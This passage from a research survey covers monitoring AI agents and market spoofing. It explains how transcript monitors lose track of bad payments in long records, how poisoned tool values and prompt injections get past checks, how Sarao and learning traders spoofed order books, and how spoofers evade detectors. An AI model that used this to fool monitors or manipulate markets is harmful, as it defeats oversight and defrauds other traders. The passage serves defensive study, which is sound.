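The researchers started from honest records of an agent that reads a user's email to find out what she owes her friends, then pays them. In one of four tests, the user asks for a payment to jake.thompson@gmail.com and the agent pays jake.thompsom@gmail.com. They added irrelevant email and file searches to produce records in six length bands, from under 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to over 50,000. They placed the bad payment near the beginning, middle or end, and paired each bad record with an honest version. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, rated how suspicious each record was, from 1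 to 5.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the results by length were as follows:

- In the shorter records, the bad versions scored reasonably far above the honest ones.
- As the records grew, the gap narrowed. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors could even give honest records the higher scores.
- Above 50,000 tokens, the gap was close to zero.

The collapse was especially sharp in the address test and in another where the agent split a large prohibited payment into several small ones.

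As records got longer in the address test, the share of added material also rose, from about 10% between 20,000 and 30,000 tokens to 47% in the next band. The monitor may have missed the address among unrelated searches, and a long record of relevant work might be easier to monitor. The split-payment test suggests that length matters too, because the gap still collapsed even though added material stayed at about 10% or less in every band.

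Yang and colleagues got better results when one model extracted the relevant facts into a short ledger and another scored only the ledger. The gap then stayed above 1.5 points in most of the tests even beyond 50,000 tokens, although the weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex tests. The comparison is not quite fair to the ordinary monitor, whose instructions were to look for suspicious behaviour in general. In the address test, the ledger instructions were to verify the recipient, copy the exact address from the tool call and mark it as a pass or a fail, so some of the improvement must come from the more specific instructions.

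Once someone has decided to check the recipient, ordinary code can compare two addresses letter by letter, however long the record is. If the request doesn't contain the right value, a second source may. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that had to copy a software project's address from a forum thread, where the address contained the user name "tpepe" instead of "tpope". The model had learned the correct spelling in training, a query to GitHub confirmed it, and the agent copied the genuine project.

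### Wrong values from permitted sources

Provenance shows where a value came from, but the value may still be wrong. AuthGraph's scope, as Wang, Li and Tian define it, excludes attackers who corrupt the authorized source itself. An outdated directory or a mistake in the agent's arithmetic can do the same harm without an attacker. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), a paper on biomedical research agents, observes that a complete provenance record preserves a wrongly computed value as faithfully as a correct one. AuthorityFlow's support check may catch some of these errors, but it depends on how well its auxiliary model can judge whether the evidence supports the value.

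Several defences published in October and November 2026 compare the value with something other than its source. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes IntentFlow, which compares the value with the user's request. If the user says "send the summary to my manager" and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory, the source is trustworthy but the recipient is wrong. Checking the source alone let through all 50 attacks of this kind, while IntentFlow blocked them all and allowed all 50 matching honest tasks. A simplified version of CaMeL also blocked every attack, but it rejected 16 honest tasks because it required each value to appear word for word in the request.

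These results depend on a correct statement of the user's intent, which the benchmark supplied, and on a hand-made directory that links phrases such as "my manager" to addresses. In a separate test where the agent had to choose the right web address for a query, IntentFlow allowed only 14 of 30 honest requests. It allowed 28 when it could ask the user, assuming the user always answered correctly. None of the four tools in the experiments takes an amount of money. A user who asks for more office paper has not stated a price, so there is no user's price to compare with the agent's.

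*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DeRef, a method that tries to work out the missing reference value. One model reads the agent's full history, except for the value the agent proposed, and writes down what each argument should be and why. A second model, the judge, then uses this reference to score the proposed value. When the first model could see the proposed value, it endorsed a wrong value up to six times as often.

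In one test, the researchers moved the source of the correct value outside the part of the history shown to the judges and left a wrong value in view. The AUROC of four judges fell to between 0.40 and 0.49, no better than guessing. With DeRef's references, their AUROC rose to between 0.98 and 1.00. The gains on ordinary benchmarks were smaller. With Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.95 on tasks with many steps and from 0.89 to 0.92 on financial queries.

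However, the judge's accuracy depends on the reference. When Ma and colleagues replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one on two of the benchmarks, AUROC fell from at least 0.92 to between 0.43 and 0.78. An attacker who misled the model that writes the references could therefore get the judge to approve a bad value, so a company using DeRef would still need to control which sources that model relies on.

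Software can check a calculated value by repeating the calculation. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) applies this to research papers that AI agents write. For each number, the agent supplies a few lines of code that derive it from the raw data. A program reruns the code on a copy of the data saved before the agent started, and rejects the number if the result differs from it at the printed precision. When this check ran automatically at each edit, it removed every error that the researchers had planted. When the researchers' main writing agent could choose whether to run it, as many errors remained as with no check.

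The same method could verify an invoice total, but it would not show whether the agent chose the right calculation. An agent that averaged only a supplier's two highest quotes would pass if it calculated the average correctly. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring that a trusted contract permit the type of calculation. Repeating the calculation must then give a result that matches the agent's value within the contract's tolerance. Any bias smaller than that tolerance would still pass.

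Formal rules can cover limits that depend on earlier actions, such as a cap on total spending. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks each call against such rules and the live database, so an agent cannot get a call approved by asserting that a customer has agreed. In customer-service tests, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the rules forbade, and guarded agents made none.

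In a separate set of tests, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of indirect prompt injections from 22.3% to 3.8%, but the share of honest tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Much of that loss came from the permissions, which let agents read data but not change it. In telecom, where the honest tasks required no changes, the completion rate stayed the same.

A cap on a total can still let through a bad combination of permitted payments. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payer who approves payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, with an alternative recipient for each and a rule that at most one recipient may change. The payer then changes the recipient of the 12 units, but the payment system can't verify this before the money is due. If the system caps the total paid to alternative recipients at 12 units, an agent controlled by an attacker can send 12 to the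 old recipient and 4 to each of the three alternatives that the payer didn't choose, so all 24 units go to the wrong people.

Allowing only one payment to an alternative recipient reduces the worst loss to 16 units. No rule can reduce it further without blocking an approved plan that sends 12 units to the original recipient and 4 to an alternative.

The hardest values to check are those the user has left to the agent. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) makes this point about tasks in which an agent selects from a catalogue. A check that requires the user to supply the name prevents the agent from doing the task, while one that allows any name in the catalogue also allows the attacker's. The same problem arises when an office agent accepts the higher of two genuine quotes from approved suppliers, because the price comes from a permitted source, the total is correct, and the purchase is what the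 user asked for. A model that derived the expected price from both quotes could identify the lower one as correct, but only if the user had made price the deciding factor rather than delivery time.

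## Spoofing, and trading algorithms that learn it

The defences against parameter poisoning check where a value came from. This does not help against spoofing, because the trader chooses every price and quantity itself, and each order is a real offer that anyone can accept until the trader cancels it. Spoofing deceives other traders through how the orders look to them.

### The order book and its imbalance

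Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a given quantity at a given price or better. It stays in the book until somebody trades with it or its owner cancels it. The best bid is the highest price any buyer is offering, the best ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. Orders at the same price form a queue, with the earliest first. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which trades at once at the best price on the other side.

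A seller who posts a limit order at the ask gets a better price than one who sells at once at the bid, but has to wait for a buyer. The wait depends partly on the order-book imbalance. If B is the quantity waiting at the best bid and A the quantity at the best ask, the imbalance is

I = (B − A)/(B + A),

which is close to 1 when nearly all the waiting orders are to buy and close to −1 when nearly all are to sell. With 300 shares on each side, it is 0. If someone adds a buy order for 1,200 shares at the best bid, it becomes (1,500 − 300)/(1,500 + 300) = 0.67. When that person cancels the order, it returns to 0.

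Traders tend to read a surplus of buy orders as a sign that the price will rise, so they hurry to buy. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, a doctoral thesis, measured this in Nasdaq data from April 2023, counting the book as buy-heavy above 1/3 and sell-heavy below −1/3. These are the figures for Apple shares:

| | Sell-heavy | Neutral | Buy-heavy |
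|---|---|---|---|
| Market orders to buy, per second | 0.060 | 0.176 | 0.525 |
| Market orders to sell, per second | 0.606 | 0.179 | 0.058 |
| Chance that a sell order at the ask fills within a second | 10.5% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| Chance that a buy order at the bid fills within a second | 22.0% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

A trader who wants to sell in a neutral book can post a sell order at the ask and a much larger buy order at the bid. If other traders respond to this false imbalance as they do to a real one, the chance of selling within a second rises from 12.9% to 19.1%. The trader then cancels the buy order.

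The exchange receives two new orders and a cancellation, which are among the most common messages it handles. The trader deceives others by making the buy order much larger than needed, pricing it close enough to the market to be noticed but unlikely to be reached in time, and cancelling it once the sell order has filled. None of these choices is improper by itself, and only someone who knows that both orders belong to the same trader can see that the cancellation followed the trader's own sale.

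### The Sarao case

Navinder Singh Sarao traded from his home in west London, mainly in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts on a US share index that trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and admitted gaining at least $12.87 million from four spoofing techniques.

Sarao's most profitable spoofing technique depended on the price of the orders. A program placed a block of typically five sell orders at successive prices, the nearest at least two price steps above the best ask. When the market moved, the program moved the whole block with it, usually within half a second, so the orders stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. Sarao activated the program about 3,653 times, producing 19,888 orders. On 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash" in US share prices,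 these orders made up over 20% of the sell side on average while the program was running. If the two sides were otherwise equal, that would move the imbalance of the whole book from 0 to −0.11. The imbalance at the best quotes would not change, so a monitor that measured only those quotes would not detect the orders.

Sarao also used a program that added one contract to his order whenever somebody queued behind it at the same price. The increase sent his order to the back of the queue, so everyone else's orders at that price would fill first. In a log, this looks like a trader who wants to buy or sell slightly more.

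A third used size and timing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015) describes an example from 3 March 2014. Sarao placed an order to buy 2,000 contracts at 1,839.25 and, about 0.2 seconds later, an order to sell 169 at 1,839.50. He cancelled the buy order in less than a second, after part of the sell order had filled. About three seconds later he placed another buy order for 2,000, and the rest of the sell order filled within a millisecond. He cancelled that order to buy half a second after placing it.

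Each contract is worth 50 times the index, so each buy order had a face value of about $184 million. By selling at the ask instead of the bid, Sarao gained $12.50 a contract, or about $2,100 in all. Both large orders were within the exchange's limit of 2,000 contracts per order, so a gate that checked only order size would have let them through.

How long an order lasts is not a reliable sign of spoofing either. Sarao cancelled most of his 2,000-contract orders within two seconds, but the spoofing count he pleaded guilty to concerned five sell orders that stood for almost an hour and a half. Each was for 300 contracts, and they were initially placed four to eight price levels above the best ask.

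Sarao's emails showed why he placed the orders in his trading records. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he wrote to a programmer in February 2009, "If I am short I want to spoof it", meaning that he wanted to push the market down. He complained that he was "getting hit on my spoofs all the time", which was costing him money, whereas a trader who wanted to sell would have welcomed those trades. He asked for a function that would cancel an order when the market came close to its price. He also wanted to vary the order sizes, because other traders would notice if he kept entering the same ones.

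Treasury & Risk (2015) reported that in March 2010 Sarao explained himself to CME officials by saying he was showing a friend what "high-frequency geeks" did almost all day. He later told Eurex, a German exchange, that he used no program to reduce the chance of his orders filling, though by then he had spent more than a year commissioning such programs.

Sarao's effect on the flash crash is less certain than his intent. According to the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, he placed 135 further sell orders by early afternoon on the day of the crash and cancelled 132 of them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, alleged in *Release Number 7156-15* (2015) only that he contributed to an imbalance that contributed to the crash.

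### What the law requires

Under the US Commodity Exchange Act, a trader spoofs by placing an order while intending to cancel it before it executes. Under the CFTC's guidance, reckless trading is not enough. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, points out that a trading algorithm that learns to spoof without anyone intending it may therefore not break this rule. A company could train an algorithm to maximize profit without examining how it earns the money or writing any emails like Sarao's.

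The definition also covers only some of the ways to create a false imbalance. Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, note that it refers to cancelling, so it may miss a trader who sets a misleading order to expire. The definition applies to futures and other commodity markets, while the Securities Exchange Act bans manipulation of share prices in more general terms.

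The EU's Market Abuse Regulation depends more on effects. Article 12 covers orders, changes and cancellations that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it explicitly mentions algorithmic trading. A regulator can apply it without an email or similar evidence of intent. But every large order changes the imbalance between buy and sell orders, including orders from pension funds that want the shares. The signal is false only if the trader doesn't want the trade, so the regulator still has to consider the trader's purpose. The regulation also allows a defence of legitimate reasons and accepted market practice, and it can be hard to say what a learning algorithm's reasons were.

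The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, warns in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that a self-learning algorithm may discover, without any intent to manipulate, that placing buy orders helps it to sell. The AFM says the firm remains fully accountable for the result.

García Arenas proposes defining an algorithm's intent by whether it would be better or worse off if an order that misleads the market filled than if it didn't. If the algorithm would be worse off, the order is a spoof. If it would be better off, the algorithm is using the order for a quick purchase and resale, which García Arenas counts as manipulation but not as spoofing. In his calculations for Amazon and Cisco shares, the classification changed as the algorithm became less willing to hold stock. This counterfactual test requires access to the algorithm to calculate both outcomes, so an exchange that has only the orders cannot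 apply it.

### Experiments with trading algorithms

Researchers have studied for more than a decade whether a trading algorithm would choose to spoof. The early experiments used small reinforcement-learning systems rather than language models. Reinforcement-learning systems learn or calculate which actions bring the most reward.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader trying to reach a target level of growth as a piece on a small grid. Each cell is a different mix of two contracts, and each successful move is a trade that costs 1. A blocked cell represents a contract that is hard to buy, and a spoofing move shifts the block out of the way. From one cell, a spoofer can reach the target in two moves, while an honest trader needs four.

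With equal costs, spoofing was among the best actions in most cells. When the researchers raised its cost to 4.53, to represent a fine, only honest actions remained optimal. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective, since it was still optimal in some cells even when it shifted the block only 10% of the time. In a separate simulation on share-index prices, the spoofing strategy returned 7.68% on average over 92 days, compared with 6.85% for honest trading. But the researchers supplied spoofing as a ready-made action and assumed that it worked, so the model shows when a trader would choose to spoof, not whether an algorithm could discover spoofing.

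Byrd used a simulated share market to test whether a trading algorithm could learn to spoof. The market had 1,000 traders who acted on private estimates of the share's value and 10 fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. The learning agent could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the market, cancel or refresh that order, sell its shares, or do nothing. None of these actions is manipulative by itself. The agent's reward was its realised profit, less a small charge for each message to the exchange.

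One version of the agent could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing, so it could not spoof, and it made an average of $405 a day. The unrestricted agent learned to place large buy orders, wait for the fast traders to push up the price, and then sell. It made $61,764 a day with orders of 2,500 shares and $120,997 with orders of 1,500, mostly at the fast traders' expense. Nobody had told it to spoof, but Byrd had given it an opportunity by including traders who reacted to the order book.

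Byrd then tried to train the behaviour away. He first built a recognizer, a neural network that reads an agent's last 20 order messages and produces a score Θ between 0 (honest) and 1 (spoofing). One method used the score to reduce the reward for a profitable sale:

adjusted reward = reward × (1 − Θ).

A profit of $1,000 would count as $250 if the recognizer gave a score of 0.75. The other method made the agent less likely to choose actions that would raise the score.

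| Agent | Average profit per day | Average spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| Unable to place and cancel waiting orders | $405 | 0.000 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Less likely to choose suspicious actions | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The scores fell by about nine-tenths, and Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. That conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because the guided agents still made about 50 times as much as the restricted one, and the fast traders lost about $85,000 on average, compared with about $1,800 when the agent could not spoof. The extra actions may have allowed better honest trading, or the agents may have found a form of manipulation that the recognizer missed. The scores can't show which happened, because the same recognizer produced them and guided the training. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance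 can inhibit only behaviour that the recognizer detects.

### When a market maker learns to manipulate

Cartea and colleagues used a mathematical model to study when a market maker's best strategy would include manipulation. A market maker is a trader who earns the spread by offering both to buy and to sell. At each step in the model, the market maker can place a small or large limit order on either side, send a market order or do nothing. A filled limit order earns half the spread. Each step also carries a penalty of α × q², where q is the number of units held and α measures the market maker's dislike of holding them.

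A large buy order counts as manipulation when it tilts the order book and comes from a market maker that already holds stock and follows it with a sell order. The model lets at most one unit of a large order fill, so the extra size earns nothing directly and serves only to change what others see.

In the simplest version, a large order always tilts the book. The market maker's algorithm will then learn to manipulate, for some values of α, if two conditions hold:

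- In a buy-heavy book, sell orders fill more often than buy orders.
- In a sell-heavy book, buy orders fill more often than sell orders.

Apple meets both conditions. Within a second, the figures are 19.1% against 11.8% in a buy-heavy book and 22.0% against 10.5% in a sell-heavy one. The other five stocks in García Arenas's data (Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla) also meet both conditions, whether the time allowed is half a second, one second or five.

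The Apple figures also show why α matters. Suppose the book is sell-heavy and the market maker wants to sell one unit. An honest sell order has a 10.5% chance of filling each second, or 19.9% over two seconds and 28.3% over three. A manipulator spends the first second placing the large buy order, then has a 19.1% chance of selling in each later second if the book stays buy-heavy. Its chance of selling is therefore 19.1% over two seconds, slightly worse than with the honest order, but 34.6% over three. The buy order also has a 22% chance of filling in the meantime, which would leave the market maker holding more stock. A market maker that is strongly averse to holding stock will not accept the delay or the risk, so the algorithm doesn't learn to manipulate when α is above a certain level.

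EU rules require firms to test that their trading algorithms don't behave in unintended ways, and a firm could check these conditions before using an algorithm. But every stock in the sample meets them, so the check would give little help in choosing which algorithms to worry about. Unmet conditions wouldn't prove an algorithm safe either, because the conditions are sufficient for manipulation but not necessary. García Arenas also measured how traders respond to imbalances in ordinary trading. If a manipulator creates false imbalances often enough, other traders may stop trusting them, which would change the fill rates.

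### Telling a spoofer from a market maker

Honest market makers cancel orders constantly. When the price moves, they have to replace their old orders before someone trades against them at the outdated price. In García Arenas's data, neutral books received 74 to 89 cancellations for every 100 new limit orders, depending on the stock and the side. Sarao's 132 cancellations out of 135 orders are at the high end, but a rule that flagged every trader with a high cancellation rate would mostly catch honest firms.

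Byrd's recognizer appears to contradict this. Using only the sequence of new orders and cancellations, without each order's price, size or direction (buy or sell), it missed 18 of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and falsely flagged 556 of about 505,000 honest ones. Adding direction cut those errors to 4 and 88. Using order size alone, it caught only 8% of the spoofing.

This action-type monitor worked almost perfectly, probably because the simulation made the task easy. Byrd lists no market makers that constantly replace their orders on both sides of the book among the honest traders, and the spoofer in the training data followed a fixed script. An algorithm can also learn to look more like a market maker. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) summarises work in which Wang and Wellman trained a manipulator and a detector against each other. The manipulator first disguised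 its spoofing as market making, but eventually had to become an honest market maker to escape detection.

A better sign of spoofing is that a trader cancels a large order just after their order on the other side fills. A market maker that has just sold has, if anything, more reason to buy, because it holds less stock. Sarao typically cancelled his 2,000-contract orders within two seconds of completing the genuine trade on the other side. One such cancellation could be a coincidence, but he placed about 800 of these orders. A content monitor could compare how often a trader cancels large orders just after such a fill with how often the same trader cancels them at other times. The second rate is the reference value, and it accounts for some honest traders cancelling more than others.

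This comparison requires data that link each order to its owner. Exchanges and regulators can have such data, but as Byrd notes, public market data are anonymous. Records of completed trades are even less useful because a successful spoof never becomes a trade. Byrd cites Leangarun, Tangamchit and Thajchayapong (2016), who found that a neural network given only such records could not detect spoofing, though it could detect a "pump and dump", in which a manipulator drives up a price and then sells.

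Newer detectors try to use more of the order book. Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, used the five best prices on each side to detect orders placed behind the best quotes, as Sarao's were. One neural network learns to compress the book into a short list of numbers. A second combines these with hand-made features and learns from labelled examples to represent manipulated periods very differently from normal ones. A standard anomaly detector then scores how unusual each period is.

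The best version had an AUROC of 0.975 and caught 95% of the manipulation, compared with 0.759 and 74% for the same anomaly detector without the neural networks. But only 40% of its alerts were correct, and that share would fall if spoofing were rarer than in the test data.

Lin and Yang also found that spoofing across several price levels was harder to detect than spoofing at one level. Their test cases were artificial spoofing orders inserted into one day of Nasdaq data from January 2015, covering three stocks. Other traders' orders were already fixed and could not respond to the inserted ones, so the detector could not learn from the market's reaction. Byrd used a simulation partly to avoid this problem, though its traders were less realistic.

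The AFM advises regulators to monitor how algorithms behave in live trading rather than rely on the constraints that firms build into them, because later training can weaken those constraints. It also wants firms to document each version of a model, when they retrained it, any changes to its objective and any staff interventions. Such records could show when an algorithm began to spoof and whether anyone noticed. They would reveal less about why it began if its objective had always been profit, as it was for Byrd's unrestricted agent.

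## Order limits and wallet checks tested on language-model traders

Byrd tried to stop an algorithm from spoofing by changing how it learned. A broker can't retrain the AI agents its customers bring, but it can check each order before it reaches the market. Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reported in May that customers of Robinhood, a US retail broker, would soon be able to let agents trade shares from a separate account. The agent can access only the money in that account.

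Rule 15c3-5 of the SEC, the US securities regulator, already requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed suitable limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period. The controls must also block orders that would put a customer over a preset total limit on credit or capital. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, covers testing whether these controls block orders when they should.

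Research prototypes often lack these limits. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). Seven had released code, and none of the seven enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic exit after a set loss) outside the language model.

### A simulated market for testing limits

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated market to measure the benefits and drawbacks of order limits. One trader, either an LLM or a fixed script, trades a single asset against background buy and sell orders. Each side of the order book has orders at three prices, with 10 lots (units of quantity) at each price. The researchers generate the asset's underlying value and the background trades in advance, so they can test every set of limits on the same market path. They can also let prices respond to imbalance in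 the order book, so that a trader who makes the book buy-heavy may push the price up.

The simpler of the two gates checks each order separately. It rejects a limit order larger than twice the reference depth (the typical quantity other traders offer at the best bid and best ask). It also rejects an order that would trade with one of the account's own waiting orders, or that would spread the account's orders on one side over more than two prices. With a reference depth of 10 lots, the per-order gate rejects an order for 60 lots but accepts six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. The aggregate gate adds a cap on the account's total waiting quantity on each side, also at twice the reference depth, so it accepts only the first two of those six. Both gates can also reject new orders from an account that has recently cancelled more than 90% of its orders.

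A detector then checks the record of orders and trades against four conduct rules. Three cover variants of spoofing, in which the trader cancels a large order or a group of orders that is mostly unfilled after trading on the other side of the market. The fourth covers self-matches, trades in which the same account is both buyer and seller. The detector is a content monitor because its rules depend on prices, quantities, times and ownership.

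Nandi and colleagues measured three things separately. Detection is the share of sessions that raise an alert. Cost includes the trading that honest traders lose and the false alerts they receive. Prevention depends on how much a strategy still gains from moving the price when a gate is in place. To measure that gain, the researchers ran the strategy twice on the same market path, once with the price response and once without it, and calculated

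D = V(response on) − V(response off),

where V is the trader's final wealth. This is a counterfactual test of the market instead of the trader. A positive D means the strategy benefited from the response, but the strategy can still lose money overall.

### What the language models did

The researchers ran 1,680 sessions with two Claude models, 1,440 with Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Sonnet 5.5. Each session simulated 12 minutes of trading, and the model could place or cancel orders once a minute. It saw the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reason for any rejection. Its task was to buy 40 lots cheaply in half the sessions and to act as a market maker in the rest. Some prompts added a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

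The buying task produced no alerts at all. These are the results for market making, where "two-sided fills" means the smaller of the quantities bought and sold, averaged over complete sessions:

| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Two-sided fills (lots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Per-order | 0 of 120 | 13.1 |
| Haiku, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
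| Haiku, reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, reminder | Per-order | 0 of 120 | 10.4 |
| Haiku, reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

Every alert was for a self-match, which looks like a wash trade but can easily happen by accident. For example, a market maker will trade with itself if it raises its buying price above its old selling price without first cancelling the old sell order. Nothing in the results suggests that either model traded with itself to create false activity.

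The aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by an average of 3.2 lots, about 15%. Very little of this loss came from the aggregate cap. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on the number of prices, 16 would have been self-matches, and only 9 exceeded the cap. A broker that recorded only the lost trading might relax the cap and recover almost none of it.

For Sonnet, the reminder cut the number of ungated sessions with alerts from 10 of 30 to 2 of 30, without a detectable loss of fills. For Haiku, which rarely traded with itself anyway, it reduced fills by 2.8 lots and had no detectable effect on alerts. It also seems to have made Haiku's replies less reliable. Of Haiku's 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, 45 contained a reply that the simulator could not read, compared with 4 of 360 without it. Nandi and colleagues left such sessions out of their comparisons,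 which could bias the estimates.

The numbers for Sonnet are small, and the results come from two models by one company, with one wording of each prompt. The absence of spoofing alerts is also weak evidence about agents in general, since both tasks were honest and neither pressured the model to make a profit.

### When zero alerts are guaranteed

The table shows no alerts in any gated session. Self-match alerts were impossible in these sessions because both gates reject any order that would trade with the account's own orders. Sonnet still tried to place 16 such orders, which appear only in the record of rejected orders.

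The same problem affects the rule for groups of orders, though less obviously. The aggregate gate caps an account's waiting quantity at twice the reference depth, but the rule raises an alert at three times the depth. With a depth of 10 lots, the account has at most 20 lots waiting after the gate accepts an order, while the alert requires 30. Until the gate checks the next order, the total can only fall as orders trade or the account cancels them.

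If the cap's multiple, m, is less than the alert's multiple, k, the total waiting quantity can't reach the alert level, even if market depth changes. Let d be the depth when the gate accepted the last order in the group. The total is then at most m × d. The alert level is k times the largest depth recorded for any order in the group, so it is at least k × d, which is greater than m × d.

Nandi and colleagues demonstrated this with a script that repeatedly placed a group of small orders on one side, traded on the other and cancelled what was left. With no gate, or with only the per-order gate, the group rule raised an alert in all 40 sessions. With the aggregate gate it raised none, and a company could not tell from that result alone whether its detector worked.

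An office that blocks purchases above 10,000 dollars and raises an alert above 15,000 has the same problem, because the block stops every purchase that would trigger the alert. The office could apply the alert to all attempted purchases, including blocked ones, or set the alert below the block. An alert at 8,000 dollars could fire, but the office would have to find out how many honest purchases exceed that amount.

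The assumptions of a simulation can settle the measure of prevention in advance too. In one version of TradeGauntlet, prices respond only if the imbalance exceeds 0.4. The background orders supply 30 lots on each side, so a trader at the 20-lot cap can create an imbalance of

I = (50 − 30)/(50 + 30) = 0.25.

Trades sometimes reduce the background orders and raise this figure, but it never exceeded 0.282 in a check of 40 randomly drawn gated strategies. The cap therefore appears to eliminate any gain made by moving the price. When the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2, the script kept its full gain of 48 tick-lots under the same cap (one tick-lot is the smallest price step on one lot). Neither result measures how well the cap would work in a real market, because the researchers chose the thresholds.

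### A detector that caught everything it was trained to catch

Nandi and colleagues ran an automated search for strategies that would profit from moving the price without triggering an alert, and found some that the conduct rules missed completely. They also asked Sonnet 5.5 to run the search, but it refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead.

The researchers then built a different detector, a logistic regression that scores a session by adding up seven weighted measurements, including the ratio of orders to trades and the share of displayed quantity that the account cancelled. They trained it on 600 sessions of strategies drawn at random from the family the search had explored and 50 sessions of five honest trading scripts. It flagged all 2,400 test sessions of the strategies the search had found, while the conduct rules had flagged none of those sessions.

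The detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of an honest large market maker, but none of the 400 sessions of the other honest scripts. The false-positive rate is 3% across all 500 sessions, but a large market maker trading under these conditions would be flagged in about one session in seven. If 1% of sessions were manipulative and all the others came from traders like this one, the detector would catch every manipulation, but only about 6% of its alerts would be correct.

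The perfect score applies only to the family of strategies on which the detector was trained. The most heavily weighted measurement was how often the account traded by market order. Every strategy in the family used market orders, while the honest scripts mostly waited for others to accept their prices. The detector may have learned to recognise how these particular programs trade, much as Zavrak's classifiers could recognise tasks by their tools. It might flag an honest investor who often uses market orders and miss other kinds of manipulator.

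A simpler detector, based only on the ratio of orders and cancellations to trades, did worse on both counts. It caught 76% of the searched sessions and flagged 22 of the large market maker's 100 sessions. Adding it to the learned detector and the conduct rules caught no more of the searched sessions and raised false alerts on that trader to 23.

The conduct rules raised no false alerts in this comparison, but a small change in an honest trader's timing could produce many. The spoofing rules apply only to orders that the trader cancels within 180 seconds. In a separate test, an honest market maker that replaced its orders every 170 seconds triggered an alert in 39 of 40 sessions, and one that replaced them every 190 seconds triggered none. The low false-positive rate in the main comparison is partly due to which honest traders the researchers included. For instance, a script that only buys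 cannot trigger a rule that requires a trade on the other side.

### What the limits cost honest traders

To measure the gates' effect on legitimate business, the researchers ran five honest scripts with the aggregate cap on and the cancellation limit off. Prices responded to imbalance as they did in one day of Nasdaq data for Microsoft shares.

| Honest trader | Cap at twice the depth | Cap at the depth |
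|---|---|---|
| Buyer following a schedule | No meaningful change | Completes 20 percentage points less of its order |
| Buyer using 10-lot slices | No meaningful change | Completes 8 percentage points less |
| Small market maker | No change | No change |
| Large market maker | Trades 1.7 lots more | Loses nearly all its trading |
| Patient market maker | Trades 31% less | Loses nearly all its trading |

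Lost volume is an imperfect measure of harm. The patient market maker, which keeps its quotes in place for longer, lost 31% of its volume under the looser cap. But the researchers detected no change in its profit, and it held less stock on average.

The limit on cancellations hurt the large market maker more than the looser cap did. Together they reduced its volume by 9% in a 12-minute session. In a separate hour-long test, it traded 74 lots instead of 301 because the gate kept suspending it for replacing its quotes so often.

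Under gradual price responses, two of which were fitted to Nasdaq data, the most profitable strategy found in any search gained about 37% to 44% less with a cap at twice the depth, and 59% to 67% less with the stricter cap. These figures are rough because the researchers picked the best results after seeing the test scores, and repeated searches differed considerably. In ABIDES, a simulator in which other trading programs determine the price, larger groups of orders moved the price no further than smaller ones did. This suggests that the figures overstate the cap's benefit, since limiting the size of those groups would remove less of the gain.

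Honest traders gained from the price response as well. The patient market maker gained because its quotes also tilt the order book. With the Microsoft response, its D was 10.7 tick-lots, more than that of any strategy the search found. A positive D is therefore not evidence of manipulation, and a cap that reduces D also reduces honest traders' gains.

### Ten agents with instructions to manipulate

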